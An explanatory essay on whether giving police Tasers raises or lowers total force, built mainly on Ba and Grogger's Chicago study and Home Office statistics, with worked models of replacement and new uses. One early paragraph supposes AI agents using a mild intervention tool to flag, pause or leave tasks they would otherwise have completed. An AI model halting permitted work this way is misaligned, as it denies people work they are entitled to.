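# Whether adding intermediate force options such as Tasers raises or lowers overall force

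## What intermediate force options are and how force is counted

Intermediate force options are tools police officers carry for situations too dangerous for bare hands but not dangerous enough to justify a gun. The best known is the Taser, the dominant brand of conducted energy weapon, which is a handheld device that delivers an electric shock. Others include pepper spray, batons and launchers that fire soft impact rounds. These weapons are called less-lethal because they are meant to subdue a person with a low, but not zero, risk of death. About 15,000 police agencies had Tasers by 2011, according to US government figures cited in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018).

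Giving officers such a tool could raise or lower the amount of force they use overall. If an officer facing a man with a knife has only a baton and a pistol, she may shoot him. With a Taser, she may not have to. But if a drunk man refuses to get out of his car, she may use the Taser to end the encounter in five seconds instead of spending twenty minutes talking him out. The net effect is an empirical question, and the answer can change within one city. Ba and Grogger estimate that Tasers first raised the number of force incidents among Chicago's patrol officers and then, after retraining, lowered it.

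A similar question applies to AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. Developers can give an agent a mild intervention tool, which lets it respond to a concern about a task by flagging the problem, pausing, reporting to an overseer or leaving the conversation. The agent might use the tool instead of doing something more drastic, or in cases where it would otherwise have carried on with the work.

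### What the weapons do

In probe mode, a Taser fires two barbed darts connected by thin wires to the handset. Current passes through the body between the darts and makes the muscles contract involuntarily, which disables the person for as long as the shock lasts (five seconds in a standard cycle) and often makes them fall. In drive-stun mode, the officer presses the handset directly against the body. This hurts but does not lock the muscles, so it works only if the person complies because of the pain.

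Drive-stun has become rare in places with good recent figures. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) include 2,553 Taser discharges of known type in the year to March 2025. Officers fired the darts in 2,515 of them and used plain drive-stun in 10. The other 28 were "angled drive-stuns", used when a dart has missed or the darts have landed too close together. The officer presses the handset to another part of the body to complete the circuit and produce the muscle-locking effect. The Chicago Police Department's *Taser Use Incidents* (2025), a draft order, prohibits drive-stuns and notes that the department's current devices cannot perform them. By early October 2025 the Home Office had authorised a ten-shot model for police in the UK, according to the Omega Research Foundation's *Taser 10* (2025), but most of the research concerns older devices.

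An officer can also use a Taser without firing it. The Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025) distinguishes four ways: drawing the device where someone could reasonably perceive that as force, aiming it at a person, putting its red laser dot on the person's body, and "arcing" it, which means making it spark in the air. These are threats that shock no one, and whether threats count as force greatly affects the statistics.

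Pepper spray irritates, a baton strikes, and an impact round does roughly what a baton does from a distance. The British version, called an "attenuating energy projectile", is a soft-nosed projectile fired from a single-shot launcher. Each police department decides how these weapons rank against a Taser. Departments tie the ranking to how much resistance the officer meets, and it is not a measurement of harm.

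### Levels of resistance

Chicago is a useful example because one of the main studies uses data generated under its rules. The Chicago Police Department's *FAQs* define passive resistance as not moving in response to an officer's direction, active resistance as movement to avoid the officer's control, and assailant behaviour as actions or threats likely to cause physical injury. Someone who does as the officer asks is cooperative, or compliant. The table follows Ba and Grogger's summary of the rules Chicago issued between 2012 and 2016. The rules permit at each level of resistance everything they permit at lower levels.

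| Resistance | Force the rules permitted | Did the officer have to file a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Police presence, verbal control | Only if the person was hurt or claimed to be |
| Passive | Holds, pain-compliance techniques, control instruments | Only if the person was hurt or claimed to be |
| Active | Taser, pepper spray, dogs, acoustic device, stunning | Yes, with an exception for some people who only fled |
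| Assailant | Strikes, kicks, batons, impact rounds | Yes |
| Assailant likely to cause death or serious injury | Chokeholds, firearms | Yes |

Under these rules the Taser ranked level with pepper spray and one step below the baton. An officer could use it on someone who pulled an arm away, but not on someone who sat down and refused to move. With a supervisor's approval, officers could use pepper spray on passive resisters in some circumstances. The draft order of November 2025 is much stricter. It still allows the Taser against assailants, but allows it against active resisters only under added conditions, such as a reasonable belief that the person is armed and poses a risk of serious injury when other options are unavailable or would fail.

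### How often officers carry and use Tasers

Officers in England and Wales filed 812,449 force reports in the year to March 2025, and 33,421 of those, about 4 percent, involved a Taser. Of the Taser reports that stated how the device was used, only 8 percent (2,557) recorded a discharge. Of those, 22 percent involved more than one firing, and 10 percent involved a shock longer than the standard five seconds.

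The Home Office has also begun to ask whether officers who used force had a Taser available. Among the 79 percent of reports with an answer, 46 percent of officers did, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Those officers drew, aimed or fired it in 11 percent of their reports, and fired or otherwise discharged it in 0.9 percent. So officers who had a Taser usually didn't use it, even when they used force. But these figures exclude encounters that officers with Tasers settled by talking, and without those nobody can work out how often having a Taser leads to force.

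Taser use in England and Wales doubled between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2021 and has been flat since. The Home Office attributes the rise to more trained officers, more devices and better record-keeping, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Its next annual figures, *Police use of force statistics, April 2025 to March 2026*, are due in October or November 2026. The PSNI's *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026) already covers that year. It reports 22,827 uses of force, 20 percent more than the year before, and a fall in Taser use.

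Chicago police officers now rarely fire their Tasers. The Chicago Police Department counted 105 Taser discharges and 15 pepper spray discharges in 2025. Taser use there has fallen 88 percent since 2010, but starting from that year makes the decline look larger, because use rose sharply when patrol officers first received Tasers in 2010.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

Someone who claims that Tasers "reduce force" may mean that officers use force less often, that they use milder force, that fewer people are hurt, or that fewer people die. These measures can move in different directions. If officers use Tasers where they would have used batons, the number of force incidents stays the same, and whether severity falls depends on how the two weapons are ranked. If officers also use Tasers on people they would previously have persuaded to comply, the number of incidents rises, while the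 average incident may become milder.

Total force, all the force officers use over a period, can therefore mean either a count of incidents or a sum that weights each incident by its severity. The count is simpler, but it treats a firm grip and a gunshot as equal. The weighted sum requires choosing weights, and no set is obviously right. Researchers whom Chicago's police department engaged to study force in 2020–2023 scored both resistance and force from 1 to 5 and compared the two. They found that officers on average used less force than the rules allowed. This method is a sensible check on compliance with policy but a shakier measure of harm, because a five-point scale treats every step up as the same size.

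Most studies report the number of injuries per force incident, a rate that can fall even as total injuries rise. Imagine a department with 1,000 incidents a year and injuries in 30 percent of them, or 300 injuries. If it buys Tasers and the rate drops to 25 percent but incidents rise to 1,300, injuries increase to 325. Ba and Grogger make this criticism of most of the earlier research, which analyzed individual incidents and so could not detect a change in their number.

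Deaths are so much rarer than the other outcomes that they barely affect any of these totals, and a different body may count them. In England and Wales, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) does this, sorting deaths into categories such as fatal shootings and deaths in or following police custody. It has no separate category for deaths involving Tasers.

### How recording rules shape the answer

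The unit of counting also varies. In England, each report covers one officer's use of force on one person, so three officers who restrain one man file three reports. Chicago would count the same struggle as one incident with three "occurrences". The city recorded about 3,044 incidents and just under 6,500 occurrences in 2025. The choice of unit could bias a study of Tasers. If one officer with a Taser can do what used to take three officers wrestling, the English count drops from three to one, even though one man is subjected to force either way.

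What counts as force varies even more widely. English and Welsh officers must report all handcuffing, even of people who cooperate, so the Home Office expects force reports to outnumber arrests. In Chicago, fewer than 5 percent of arrests involve any force. These figures can't be used to compare how rough the two countries' police are. Counts of police shootings also conflict, though shootings should be the easiest kind of force to count. Chicago's police department lists 26 incidents in 2025 in which officers fired at a person, while the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD shot at more people last year than any other major U.S* (2026) reports 45 police shootings in the city that year, and neither source explains the gap.

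Measured Taser use depends heavily on whether drawing the device counts. It does in England and Wales, where the official total of 33,421 Taser reports is thirteen times the 2,557 that involved a discharge. Chicago's draft order excludes displaying the Taser, or using its laser or warning alert, from the definition of a discharge, and exempts Taser pointing from the department's rules on pointing firearms. If an officer who would once have punched a suspect instead shows him the red dot and he gives up, the English statistics still include a use of force, though a milder one, while a count of discharges includes none. If an officer who would once have only talked now talks with a Taser in her hand, the English statistics gain a use of force, and a count of discharges again includes none. Counting only discharges therefore overstates the reduction in force in the first case and hides the increase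 in the second.

The English figure of 92 percent non-discharges is also not a success rate for threats. The Home Office keeps only the highest category of Taser use from each report, and a report can include several other tactics. If an officer aims a Taser, puts it away and then wrestles the suspect to the ground, the incident still counts as a non-discharge.

Reporting rules for low-level force have the opposite effect and can make the Taser look worse. Under the Chicago rules in the table, an officer who put a hold on a passive resister had to file a report only if the person was hurt or alleged an injury. An officer who fired a Taser instead always had to file one. Using the Taser would therefore add a force incident to the statistics, although the officer would otherwise have used force too, of a milder sort. Ba and Grogger suspect that many minor incidents went unreported for this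 reason. Only 15 percent of the 36,112 incidents in their data involved minor force or none. Officers were injured in 19.2 percent of the "no force" incidents, compared with 16.5 percent of Taser incidents. Encounters without force are presumably no more dangerous to police than those involving a Taser, so the likelier explanation is that officers reported quiet encounters mainly when something went wrong.

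Reporting habits can also change while the written rules stay the same. Chicago's force incidents have risen since the pandemic, largely through lower-level force such as escort holds and takedowns. The department notes that its training in 2023 and 2024 stressed reporting these kinds of force. The Home Office similarly attributes part of the latest 9 percent rise in force reports to better recording. A police force that introduces Tasers and starts recording incidents more fully in the same year can therefore look more violent afterwards, even if its officers use no more force than before.

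Injury figures have the same weakness. In the year to March 2025, the Home Office reworded its injury question so that officers could separate injuries that happened during the use of force from those that did not. Earlier totals may have mixed the two. Of 41,156 reports of an injured person, 20,013 said the injury happened during the use of force, 7,596 said it did not, and the rest did not specify. The published figures also cannot be used to calculate an injury rate for Tasers, because a report that lists several tactics does not link an injury to any one of them.

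Taser darts are barbed and pierce the skin, so a Taser that works as intended in probe mode usually leaves small puncture wounds. Kaminski and colleagues (2015), as reported by Ba and Grogger, found that 81 percent of people on whom officers used Tasers were injured if punctures counted as injuries, and 32 percent if they didn't. Researchers who agree on what happened can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Tasers injure more people than other kinds of force. Most researchers leave punctures out, which seems reasonable if the aim is to compare a Taser with a baton that may break a bone, but it means that someone with two dart wounds can be counted as uninjured. In Ba and Grogger's Chicago data, 36.9 percent of Taser incidents left the person injured. Because that is close to the lower figure, they infer that Chicago's officers generally didn't count punctures either.

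## How one new option can lower force in some encounters and raise it in others

Officers can use a Taser in place of either a higher or a lower level of force, so adding one can lower force in some encounters and raise it in others. Ba and Grogger explain this with a simple model of an officer who wants to arrest someone. She can rely on talking, use a low level of force such as physical coercion, or use a high level of force such as a firearm. Each option has four expected drawbacks for her: the time it takes, the risk of injury to herself, the risk of injury to the other person (which she may only partly care about), and the risk of a sanction for using too much force. She picks the option with the smallest total.

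How bad each option is overall depends on how much the person resists. Talking has almost no downside with someone who cooperates, but it is slow and dangerous with someone who fights. Severe force is a disastrous choice against a cooperative person but may be the least bad option against an attacker. So the officer talks when resistance is low, uses mild force when it is moderate and uses severe force when it is high.

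Ba and Grogger describe all this in words. The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units, with a baton strike as the severe option.

| What the person does | Talking | Hold | Baton strike | Taser | Cheapest without a Taser | Cheapest with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1 | 5 | 20 | 8 | Talking | Talking |
| Argues and stalls | 6 | 7 | 16 | 5 | Talking | Taser |
| Pulls away | 10 | 8 | 14 | 5 | Hold | Taser |
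| Throws punches | 25 | 18 | 12 | 7 | Baton strike | Taser |

With the man throwing punches, the Taser is a downward replacement. The officer uses it instead of more severe force because it is likely to do him less harm and less likely to get her disciplined. With the man pulling away, it is an upward replacement, which she chooses over milder force if it lowers her own risk of injury. With the man who stalls, it is a new use, because she would otherwise have used no force and uses the Taser to save time. Critics call this last pattern "lazy cop syndrome", a term Ba and Grogger take from the criminologists Alpert and Dunham. The label is a bit unfair, since an officer with three calls waiting has good reasons to hurry.

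Chicago's injury figures suggest how strong these incentives are. Officers were injured in 53.6 percent of incidents that involved strikes, kicks, batons or similar force, 26.0 percent of those that peaked at pepper spray, dogs or stunning, and 16.5 percent of Taser incidents. The people they used force on were injured in 41.0, 22.3 and 36.9 percent, respectively. An officer who thinks mainly of her own safety therefore has a reason to switch to the Taser from both harsher and milder force, while one who cares equally about the other person has much less reason to switch from the milder tools. But these are raw rates, and officers choose weapons to suit the danger, so the figures don't show what a different weapon would have done in the same encounter. The Taser also has almost no advantage in officer safety over simple holds, which had an officer injury rate of 16.8 percent, and the reporting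 rules probably inflate the rate for holds.

Rules and training affect officers' choices by changing the drawbacks of each option. From 2009, Chicago's oversight agency investigated Taser incidents only if they involved serious injury or death, a minor, or someone aged 65 or over. An officer who used a Taser on a healthy adult to save time therefore ran little risk of an outside investigation. If a department increased that risk enough to raise the Taser's figure in the "argues and stalls" row from 5 to 9, the officer would go back to talking. Training that emphasizes medical dangers and personal legal liability should have a similar effect, if officers believe it.

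In the table, a hold is never the officer's best option once she has a Taser. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the Taser beats talking with a man who stalls, it must also beat a hold, because talking was already better than a hold there. With anyone who resists more, the Taser's advantage over a hold grows. With anyone who resists less, talking beats a hold. So if encounters differed only in resistance, officers who began using Tasers where they would once have talked would stop using holds. Chicago's officers kept using holds after they got Tasers. If they also used Tasers where they would once have talked, encounters must differ in some other way, such as how busy the officer is, whether a colleague is there to help, or how much she minds causing pain.

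### Adding up the three flows

The effect on total force depends on how many encounters fall into each flow. The number of force incidents changes only through new uses, because a replacement swaps one incident for another. For severity-weighted force, all three flows count. Let D be the number of downward replacements, U the number of upward replacements and N the number of new uses, and let *m*, *t* and *s* be the severity weights of mild force, the Taser and severe force. Then:

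change in incidents = N

change in weighted force = U × (*t* − *m*) + N × *t* − D × (*s* − *t*)

A hypothetical department has 1,000 encounters a year. Officers use holds, with a weight of 1, in 80 of them and strikes, with a weight of 5, in 20. Total weighted force is 180. The department then issues Tasers, which have a weight of 3, under either a loose or a strict rule.

| | No Tasers | Loose rule | Strict rule |
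|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes replaced (D) | – | 10 | 10 |
| Holds replaced (U) | – | 20 | 5 |
| New uses (N) | – | 30 | 0 |
| Force incidents | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Weighted force | 180 | 290 | 170 |

The Taser replaces the same ten strikes under both rules, which subtracts 20 points. Under the loose rule, upward replacements add 40 points and new uses add 90. Under the strict rule, the five upward replacements add only 10 points. Under either rule, a police chief could truthfully say that Tasers had halved the number of strikes.

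Total weighted force stays the same when D × (*s* − *t*) equals U × (*t* − *m*) + N × *t*. With these weights, each downward replacement lowers the total by 2 points, each upward replacement raises it by 2 and each new use raises it by 3. Ten replaced strikes therefore offset ten replaced holds, or six new uses with 2 points left over. New uses have a larger effect because they add the Taser's full weight, while a replacement changes the total only by the difference between two weights.

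Solving the same condition for the Taser's weight gives:

break-even *t* = (D × *s* + U × *m*) ÷ (D + U + N)

The break-even weight is the average severity of the force that Tasers replaced, counting zero for cases where officers would otherwise have used no force. Tasers reduce weighted force if a Taser use is less severe than this average. Under the strict rule, the break-even weight is 3.67, so a Taser weighted at 3 reduces weighted force. Under the loose rule, it is 1.17, so Tasers would reduce weighted force only if a shock were barely worse than a hold.

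Failed Taser uses make it harder to count how often Tasers replace other kinds of force. If an officer fires a Taser, misses and then uses her baton, the Taser hasn't replaced the baton. Ba and Grogger classify each incident by the highest type of force in it. Chicago ranks the baton above the Taser, so their data would show only the baton, even though the person may have endured both.

### Choosing the weights

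The weights of 1, 3 and 5 are arbitrary, and police departments disagree on the order. *Moral Evaluations of Police and Civilian Use of Force* (Celestin, 2019) notes that some agencies rank Tasers below punches and kicks, while others rank them above. Using a Taser instead of a fist would therefore count as less force in one city and more in another.

One way to weight types of force is to ask police officers. Garner and Maxwell, in *Measuring the Amount of Force Used By and Against the Police*, had 503 experienced officers score more than 60 kinds of police behaviour from 1 to 100 in the 1990s. A verbal command averaged 22.0, a pressure hold 34.7, a chemical agent 45.9, a baton 53.0 and a handgun 81.7. Tasers weren't on the list, but pepper spray, a chemical agent, is a reasonable stand-in because Chicago ranked the two together.

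Another way is to ask the public. Celestin had 667 online workers and students rate actions in short descriptions of police encounters, then placed the actions on scales where waving scored 1 and a gunshot to the head scored 6. On the scale for amount of force, twisting someone's arm and forcing him to the ground scored 3.72, a baton blow to the leg 3.82 and a Taser shock 3.94. A second scale combined ratings of how acceptable, appropriate and deserving of punishment each action was, and on it the arm twist scored 2.96, the Taser 3.27 and the baton 3.52. Respondents thought the Taser involved slightly more force than the baton but was easier to justify.

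Applying these scores to the invented department gives the results below. The zero point in each row is a harmless act, which is a verbal command for the officers' scores and a wave for the public's.

| Source of the weights | Change in weighted force, loose rule | Change in weighted force, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invented (1, 3, 5) | +61% | −5.6% |
| Officers, from Garner and Maxwell | +53% | −0.9% |
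| Public, amount of force, from Celestin | +34% | +0.8% |
| Public, moral severity, from Celestin | +35% | −0.5% |

The loose rule raises force whichever weights are used, because the 30 new uses outweigh everything else. The strict rule barely changes force on any of the three sets of real scores, and whether it raises or lowers force depends on which question the public answered. Even that direction is uncertain, because Celestin's margins of error for the amount of force in a Taser shock and a baton blow overlap.

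Most Taser uses in England and Wales involve only drawing or aiming the device, which should weigh less than a shock. Garner and Maxwell's officers scored displaying a chemical agent at 37.0, just above a hold. If every Taser use in the example were only a display and had that weight, the strict rule would cut weighted force by about 9 percent, while the loose rule would still raise it by about 21 percent.

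None of these scales was designed for adding scores together. Adding the officers' scores would count three grabs, at 33.0 each, as more force than one use of a handgun, which is implausible. The scores order actions more reliably than they measure the distances between them, and the break-even condition depends on those distances.

Even the ranking of force options by severity may be doubtful. *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy* tested one municipal department's ranking against a year of its own force records and found that the data did not fit it. Most kinds of less-lethal force looked very similar in severity. If they are equally severe, replacing one with another doesn't change the overall level of force, and only new uses would need to be measured. A simple count of incidents would then be the right measure of everything short of gunfire.

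The study also found that physical force was associated with fewer injuries to subjects than other less-lethal force, but with more injuries to officers. Anyone weighting force by harm therefore has to decide whose harm counts. If Chicago's raw injury rates applied to the ten strikes and five holds replaced under the strict rule, there would be about four fewer incidents with an injured officer and about one more with an injured subject.

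Some researchers put a price on the average incident instead of using weights. Holz, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Policing*, asked 1,035 American renters to choose between hypothetical homes that differed in rent, crime, police use of force and other features. The renters would pay $35 a month to have one fewer force incident per 10,000 residents each year, and $9 for one fewer violent crime. At that rate, the loose rule's 30 extra incidents would be as bad as roughly 120 violent crimes, and the strict rule would add no harm. But the survey's definition of force ranged from unarmed force to firearms, and of the respondents asked why force had influenced their choices, 54 percent mentioned fear of unjustified force or harm to their community. They were probably not thinking of minor force, such as an officer holding someone's arm. A price based on the average incident is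 therefore a poor guide to a policy that changes the mix of incidents.

### Injury rates and total injuries

Counting injuries avoids the argument over weights, but the injury rate per incident can fall even if Tasers make no existing encounter safer. Suppose 100 force incidents a year leave 30 people injured. After the department issues Tasers, officers handle those 100 encounters as before, but they use the Taser in 30 others that they would otherwise have settled by talking, and injure 3 people. Total injuries rise from 30 to 33, but the rate falls from 30 percent to about 25 percent because there are now 130 incidents.

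New uses of force dilute the injury rate whenever they injure a smaller share of people than existing incidents do, which is likely if the people involved were hardly resisting. Total injuries still rise unless replacing more harmful force in other encounters prevents at least as many injuries as the new uses cause. With 30 percent more incidents, an injury rate of 30 percent would have to fall below about 23 percent for total injuries to fall.

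Statistical controls can't fix the problem if the data contain only force incidents. A researcher can compare Taser incidents with baton incidents and adjust for the suspect's size, drunkenness and resistance, but evaluating the new uses requires comparing them with encounters that ended in talk, which the data leave out. Garner and Maxwell compare this kind of error to one that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings (the seals that failed) and found no link between the damage and temperature, although the link was clear in the full set of flights.

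Researchers can avoid dilution by choosing a denominator that Tasers don't inflate. Garner and Maxwell sampled 7,512 arrests, whether or not officers used force, and found physical force in 17.1 percent of them. In a sample like that, new uses during arrests would raise the share of arrests with force, but force that didn't lead to an arrest would still be missing. Ba and Grogger count injuries per 100 officers per month, which captures new uses whether or not they lead to an arrest. That measure also rises when crime rises or officers get busier, so researchers need a comparison group that faced the same conditions without the change in Taser policy.

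### Resistance that depends on the weapon

In the model, the officer sees how much the person resists and then picks a tool. But seeing the Taser could change how much the person resists before the officer chooses. It might frighten some people into giving up and provoke others into resisting more.

Small shifts like these could decide the result. The strict rule lowers the invented department's force total by 10 points. If the sight of a Taser led ten people to struggle when officers could otherwise have talked them into complying, and officers used holds on them, that reduction would disappear. If it led ten people to give up who would otherwise have needed a hold, the reduction would double. Ten people are 1 percent of the department's encounters, and only a large study could detect so small a change.

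The model also takes the arrest as given. An officer with a Taser might step into a fight alone when she would once have waited for colleagues, or stop someone she would have let walk past. Any force she used in those encounters would be additional, but a study of arrests would count them only as extra arrests.

### Officers who don't weigh costs consistently

The other assumption is that officers choose by weighing drawbacks that stay the same over time. In *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, Holz, Rivera and Ba found that these choices can shift with recent events. They studied officers whom a lottery had placed together at the police academy. When one was injured on duty, the others were 7 percent more likely to use force in the following week, and more likely to injure suspects.

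The researchers conclude that emotion led officers to use more force after a colleague was injured, which seems a better explanation than calculation. A calculating officer might also use more force, since the injury is evidence that the job is dangerous, but that danger doesn't disappear after a week, and the effect mostly did. The extra force also didn't significantly reduce the officers' own risk of injury. If the researchers are right, the same officer could talk to a stalling driver one week and use her Taser on him the next, under identical rules.

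Officers may also err by settling too quickly on one interpretation of a situation. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,070 Chicago officers, some of whom were trained to consider several interpretations before choosing one. The trained officers used less force, made fewer discretionary arrests and were less likely to get hurt, while their activity levels stayed the same.

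Ba and Grogger's model can explain part of this result, because the officer in it responds to the resistance she perceives, and training may have corrected her perception. The drop in officer injuries is harder to explain. If officers could use less force and also be safer, then some of their earlier choices were poor even for protecting themselves. An officer who hastily assumes that a confused man is defying her will treat him as if he belonged further down the table, and if she carries a Taser, that mistake can lead to an upward replacement or a new use.

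Officers may also be more willing to use force on some people than on others. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2018) found racial disparities in lower-level force that its controls could not fully explain, but none in police shootings. Fryer argues that this fits a model in which officers weigh the consequences of using force, some of them prefer to discriminate, and the consequences of shooting someone are too serious for that preference to affect the decision. Using a Taser usually carries a smaller penalty than a shooting, so on Fryer's account, prejudice could more easily affect whether an officer shocks someone or talks to them.

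## Total force before and after officers received Tasers

To tell whether Tasers raise or lower total force, researchers need to know how much force officers would have used without them. Nobody can observe that, but Ba and Grogger estimate it for Chicago, where two groups of officers received Tasers at different times.

The Chicago Police Department bought its first Tasers in 2004 and gave them only to sergeants and field training officers, who coach recruits on the job. Ba and Grogger's study calls both groups sergeants. In March 2010 the department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every patrol car. The study's data come from the department's force reports for 2005 to 2015, which cover 36,112 incidents and exclude juvenile suspects. Ba and Grogger converted the reports into monthly rates per 100 officers to compare patrol officers with sergeants, two groups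 of very different sizes.

| Incidents per 100 officers per month | January 2005 – February 2010 | March 2010 – August 2012 | September 2012 – December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

### Subtracting the sergeants' trend

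Patrol officers' total rose by 0.53 incidents per 100 officers a month after March 2010. Sergeants' total also rose, by 0.25, although they had carried Tasers throughout. If whatever raised the sergeants' total, such as more crime, raised patrol officers' total by the same amount, the new Tasers account for only the remaining 0.28. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from another's. The study's own estimate is 0.277, just over 10 percent of the patrol officers' earlier rate.

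The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the new Tasers. Nobody can check this for the years after March 2010, because by then the patrol officers had Tasers. Ba and Grogger tested whether the gap was stable beforehand and found no sign that it was changing for total force. They acknowledge that a test with so few observations might miss a real difference, though the same test detected problems in other versions of their analysis.

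### More incidents at first

The increase of 0.277 is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. If Tasers had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero almost one time in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2 percent fall in force to a 23 percent rise.

For each type of force, the study also estimates the change among patrol officers since before March 2010, minus the change among sergeants.

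| Highest type of force in the incident | March 2010 – August 2012 | September 2012 – December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.108 |
| Minor, such as holds | −0.064 | −0.102 |
| Intermediate, such as pepper spray and dogs | −0.143 | −0.516 |
| Taser | +0.518 | +0.511 |
| Major, such as strikes and batons | −0.023 | −0.139 |
| Firearm | +0.021 | −0.016 |
| All incidents | +0.277 | −0.378 |

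In the first period, Taser incidents rose by 0.518 while incidents in the other categories, apart from firearms, fell by a combined 0.255. So about half of the Taser incidents seem to have replaced incidents that officers would have reported anyway, and the other half were additional. Few of the replaced incidents involved more severe force, since major force barely fell. Minor force fell by about a quarter, and most of the remaining replacements came from intermediate force, which Chicago ranked level with the Taser. Of these estimates, only the rise in Taser use is statistically significant at the 5% level.

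In some of the additional incidents, officers may have used more serious force in place of a hold that they wouldn't have had to report. The study can't separate these incidents from new uses of force, so its count of incidents probably overstates how many people experienced force only because of Tasers.

Patrol officers may also have called in sergeants to bring a Taser before 2010. Those calls would have raised sergeants' Taser use and perhaps lowered their use of other weapons, until patrol officers got Tasers and stopped calling. Comparing patrol officers with these sergeants would make the estimated effect of the new Tasers on total force too low. Ba and Grogger ran the analysis with every incident that involved a sergeant, and again with only those that sergeants handled without patrol officers. The first version gave lower estimates, as they expected, so they report the second.

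That choice may have introduced an error in the other direction, because the patrol figures include only incidents without a sergeant. If a patrol officer in 2009 called a sergeant who then fired his Taser, the incident counted for neither group. In 2011 the officer could fire her own Taser, and the same kind of incident would count in the patrol total. Part of the first-period rise could therefore come from incidents of a kind that Chicago police already had but that the earlier patrol figures left out.

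### After the retraining of 2012

In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and required officers to recertify. The manufacturer had added material on health risks and officers' personal legal liability to its training since the previous certification. Taser use then dropped sharply among both patrol officers and sergeants. Compared with sergeants, patrol officers now had 0.378 fewer force incidents per 100 officers a month than before they received Tasers (the paper's text gives 0.368). This decline of about 14 percent is statistically significant, as are the declines in every category except firearms. Ba and Grogger conclude that Tasers had begun to replace both greater and lesser force and that training appears to matter.

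The raw rates make the fall look much less certain. Patrol officers' total in this period was 2.63, slightly higher than their starting rate of 2.59. The whole estimated fall comes from the rise in the sergeants' total, from 1.62 to 2.03. The calculation assumes that patrol officers' total would have risen similarly without Tasers. If the sergeants' rise had a cause particular to them, patrol officers' force may not have fallen at all.

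The retraining could be one such cause, at least for the estimates of individual types of force. Before 2010, sergeants used Tasers in 38 percent of their incidents. If retraining made officers warier of the weapon, sergeants would have gone back to other types of force, while patrol officers who had never received Tasers would have had no Taser use to replace. Sergeants' Taser rate did fall, from 0.62 to 0.35, while their rate for all other types of force rose from 1.00 to 1.68. Much of the apparent replacement among patrol officers reflects this shift among sergeants. For example, patrol officers' own rate of major force fell only from 0.45 to 0.42, yet the estimated reduction is 0.139.

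A switch from Tasers to other force doesn't explain why the sergeants' total rose, since a sergeant who strikes someone instead of shocking him still records one incident. The sergeants may have started reporting more fully or patrolling differently, or Tasers may have prevented a similar rise among patrol officers. The published averages aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

The last possibility would require Tasers to do more than replace other force one for one. In the second period Taser incidents rose by 0.511 while all other incidents fell by 0.881, so each Taser incident would have had to prevent about 1.7 others. Some suspects might have given up at the sight of a Taser before the officer used any reportable force, but in a randomised trial in London, officers used more force when they carried Tasers.

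The study also cannot establish that retraining caused the change between the two periods. The department retrained sergeants and patrol officers at about the same time, so no untrained group remained for comparison, and the new Taser model arrived with the new training. Patrol officers also had two more years of experience with the weapon by then. The training explanation is plausible, but a department would need to retrain some units before others to test it.

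The size of both effects also depends on whether, without Tasers, the two groups' use of force is assumed to change by the same amount or the same percentage. These assumptions give very different results because patrol officers started from a much higher rate. Sergeants' force rose by 15 percent in the first period. If patrol officers' force would have risen by the same percentage without Tasers, the estimated effect of the Tasers shrinks from 0.28 extra incidents to 0.13. In the second period, assuming equal percentage changes increases the estimated fall from 0.37 to 0.62.

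Ba and Grogger also ran models that express effects as percentages, with broadly similar results. They prefer their main analysis because 1 of its 13 outcomes failed the parallel-trends test, compared with 7 of 13 in the percentage models. That's a sensible reason, but the first-period rise, already the less certain of the two findings, still depends on the choice of model.

### Injuries and gunfire in Chicago

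The clearest benefit was fewer injuries to officers. An officer was injured in 32 percent of patrol officers' force incidents before they received Tasers and in 25 percent afterwards. Monthly incidents with an injured officer fell from 0.83 per 100 patrol officers to 0.67 in the last period. Sergeants' injuries rose slightly over the same years, so the estimated reduction relative to sergeants is larger, at 0.225, or 27 percent. This result is more convincing than the fall in total force because most of it comes from a decline among patrol officers.

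Suspects had no comparable benefit. In each of the three periods, about a quarter of patrol officers' incidents left a suspect injured. The estimates suggest slightly more injured suspects in the first period and slightly fewer in the second, but neither change is statistically significant. The first-period figure, 0.072 more incidents with an injured suspect per 100 officers a month, is about what a 10 percent rise in incidents would produce at an unchanged injury rate. The department withheld the severity of injuries as medical information, so if Tasers replaced broken bones with bruises, the improvement would not appear in the data.

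Other departments may not share Chicago's gain in officer safety. *Taser Devices* (Podratsky 2022), an undergraduate thesis, compared 18 large US police departments from 2000 to 2019. Departments that gave Tasers to a limited group of officers had 38 percent fewer officer injuries from unarmed assaults than expected. When departments extended Tasers to all patrol officers, as Chicago tried to do, these injuries were 7 percent higher than expected, a statistically insignificant difference. The thesis doesn't measure total force, so it can't show whether officers who got Tasers also entered more confrontations.

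Chicago's patrol officers didn't measurably reduce their use of guns. Estimated gun use rose slightly in the first period and fell slightly in the second, but neither change was significant. Ba and Grogger (2019) used a related method in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* and again found a large increase in Taser use but no decrease in firearm use.

Chicago's figures don't support the claim that Tasers prevent shootings, but a moderate reduction could have gone undetected. Although the 2018 data include 733 firearm incidents, far more than earlier studies had, that was only about 0.05 a month per 100 patrol officers. The margin of error for the second period runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth.

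Around three-quarters of patrol officers' force incidents involved a black suspect both before and after the change, and Ba and Grogger found no significant effect on the share of incidents involving black or Hispanic people.

### Counts without a comparison group

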